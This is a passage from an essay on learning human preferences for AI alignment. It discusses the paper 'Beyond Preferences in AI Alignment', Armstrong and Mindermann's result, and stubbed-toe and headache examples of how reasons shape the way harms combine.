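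A commenter suggested that a computer could find all the reasonable ways to extend someone's answers, then ask the person about cases where those extensions disagree. This works well for comparing ten stubbed toes with a headache, because people can imagine both. The author replied that people's statements about very unfamiliar situations are often unprincipled and contradictory, and the surveys about birds support this. The method therefore works only where people can give trustworthy answers.

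### Reasons as well as preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, questions whether preferences are the right starting point. A preference records that one option is better than another, but not why. The paper argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that nobody can reliably extend them to new options without knowing those reasons.

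The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. People first evaluate the options separately by different concepts, such as health, beauty or helpfulness. They then weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and may leave some options unranked. For example, someone may be unable to rank staying in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty against moving to a rich country without political freedom. Finally, they decide what to do. A utility function requires the second stage to rank every option, so in this model it is at best an approximation of people's preferences.

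For a stubbed toe, the concepts might include pain, money and dignity. A person who would stub their toe for $20 from a researcher may refuse the same offer from a bully who wants to film it and laugh. Someone who knew only that the person's price was $8 would predict that they accept both offers, while someone who knew they cared about dignity would expect them to refuse the bully's. A utility function could represent both choices with a penalty for humiliation, but a researcher would have to know that humiliation mattered to include one.

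The paper also suggests getting around Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that many of their apparent errors come from making sensible use of limited time and thought. This would make it implausible that someone always chooses what they like least, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea and objected that it seems extremely difficult to apply in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

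The paper also proposes giving more weight to decisions that people made after longer deliberation. The kidney experiments suggest some caution, because slower answers there were less stable. A few extra seconds isn't long deliberation, but researchers can't simply use response time to measure how carefully someone thought.

A defender of everyday preferences can accept much of this criticism. The paper acknowledges that utility functions can work for narrow tasks in which people will weigh their values against each other, and for most people a choice between a sore toe and $1,000 seems to be such a task. Any account of a person's reasons also has to predict that they would refuse a sore toe for one cent and accept one for $1,000. Knowing that someone cares about pain and money doesn't show how much of one makes up for the other, so even a researcher who knows all their reasons needs some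 of their exchange rates.

If we know why a person minds a harm, we can work out how several such harms combine, which we can't do from the price of a single one. Suppose someone wants $8 to accept a stubbed toe and $27 to accept a headache. If they mind the moment of pain, ten stubs on ten different days are probably about ten times as bad as one, and worse than the headache. But if stubs hardly hurt them, and they want $8 only because a sore toe would spoil Saturday's run, ten stubs on Friday are little worse than one, and not as bad as the headache.
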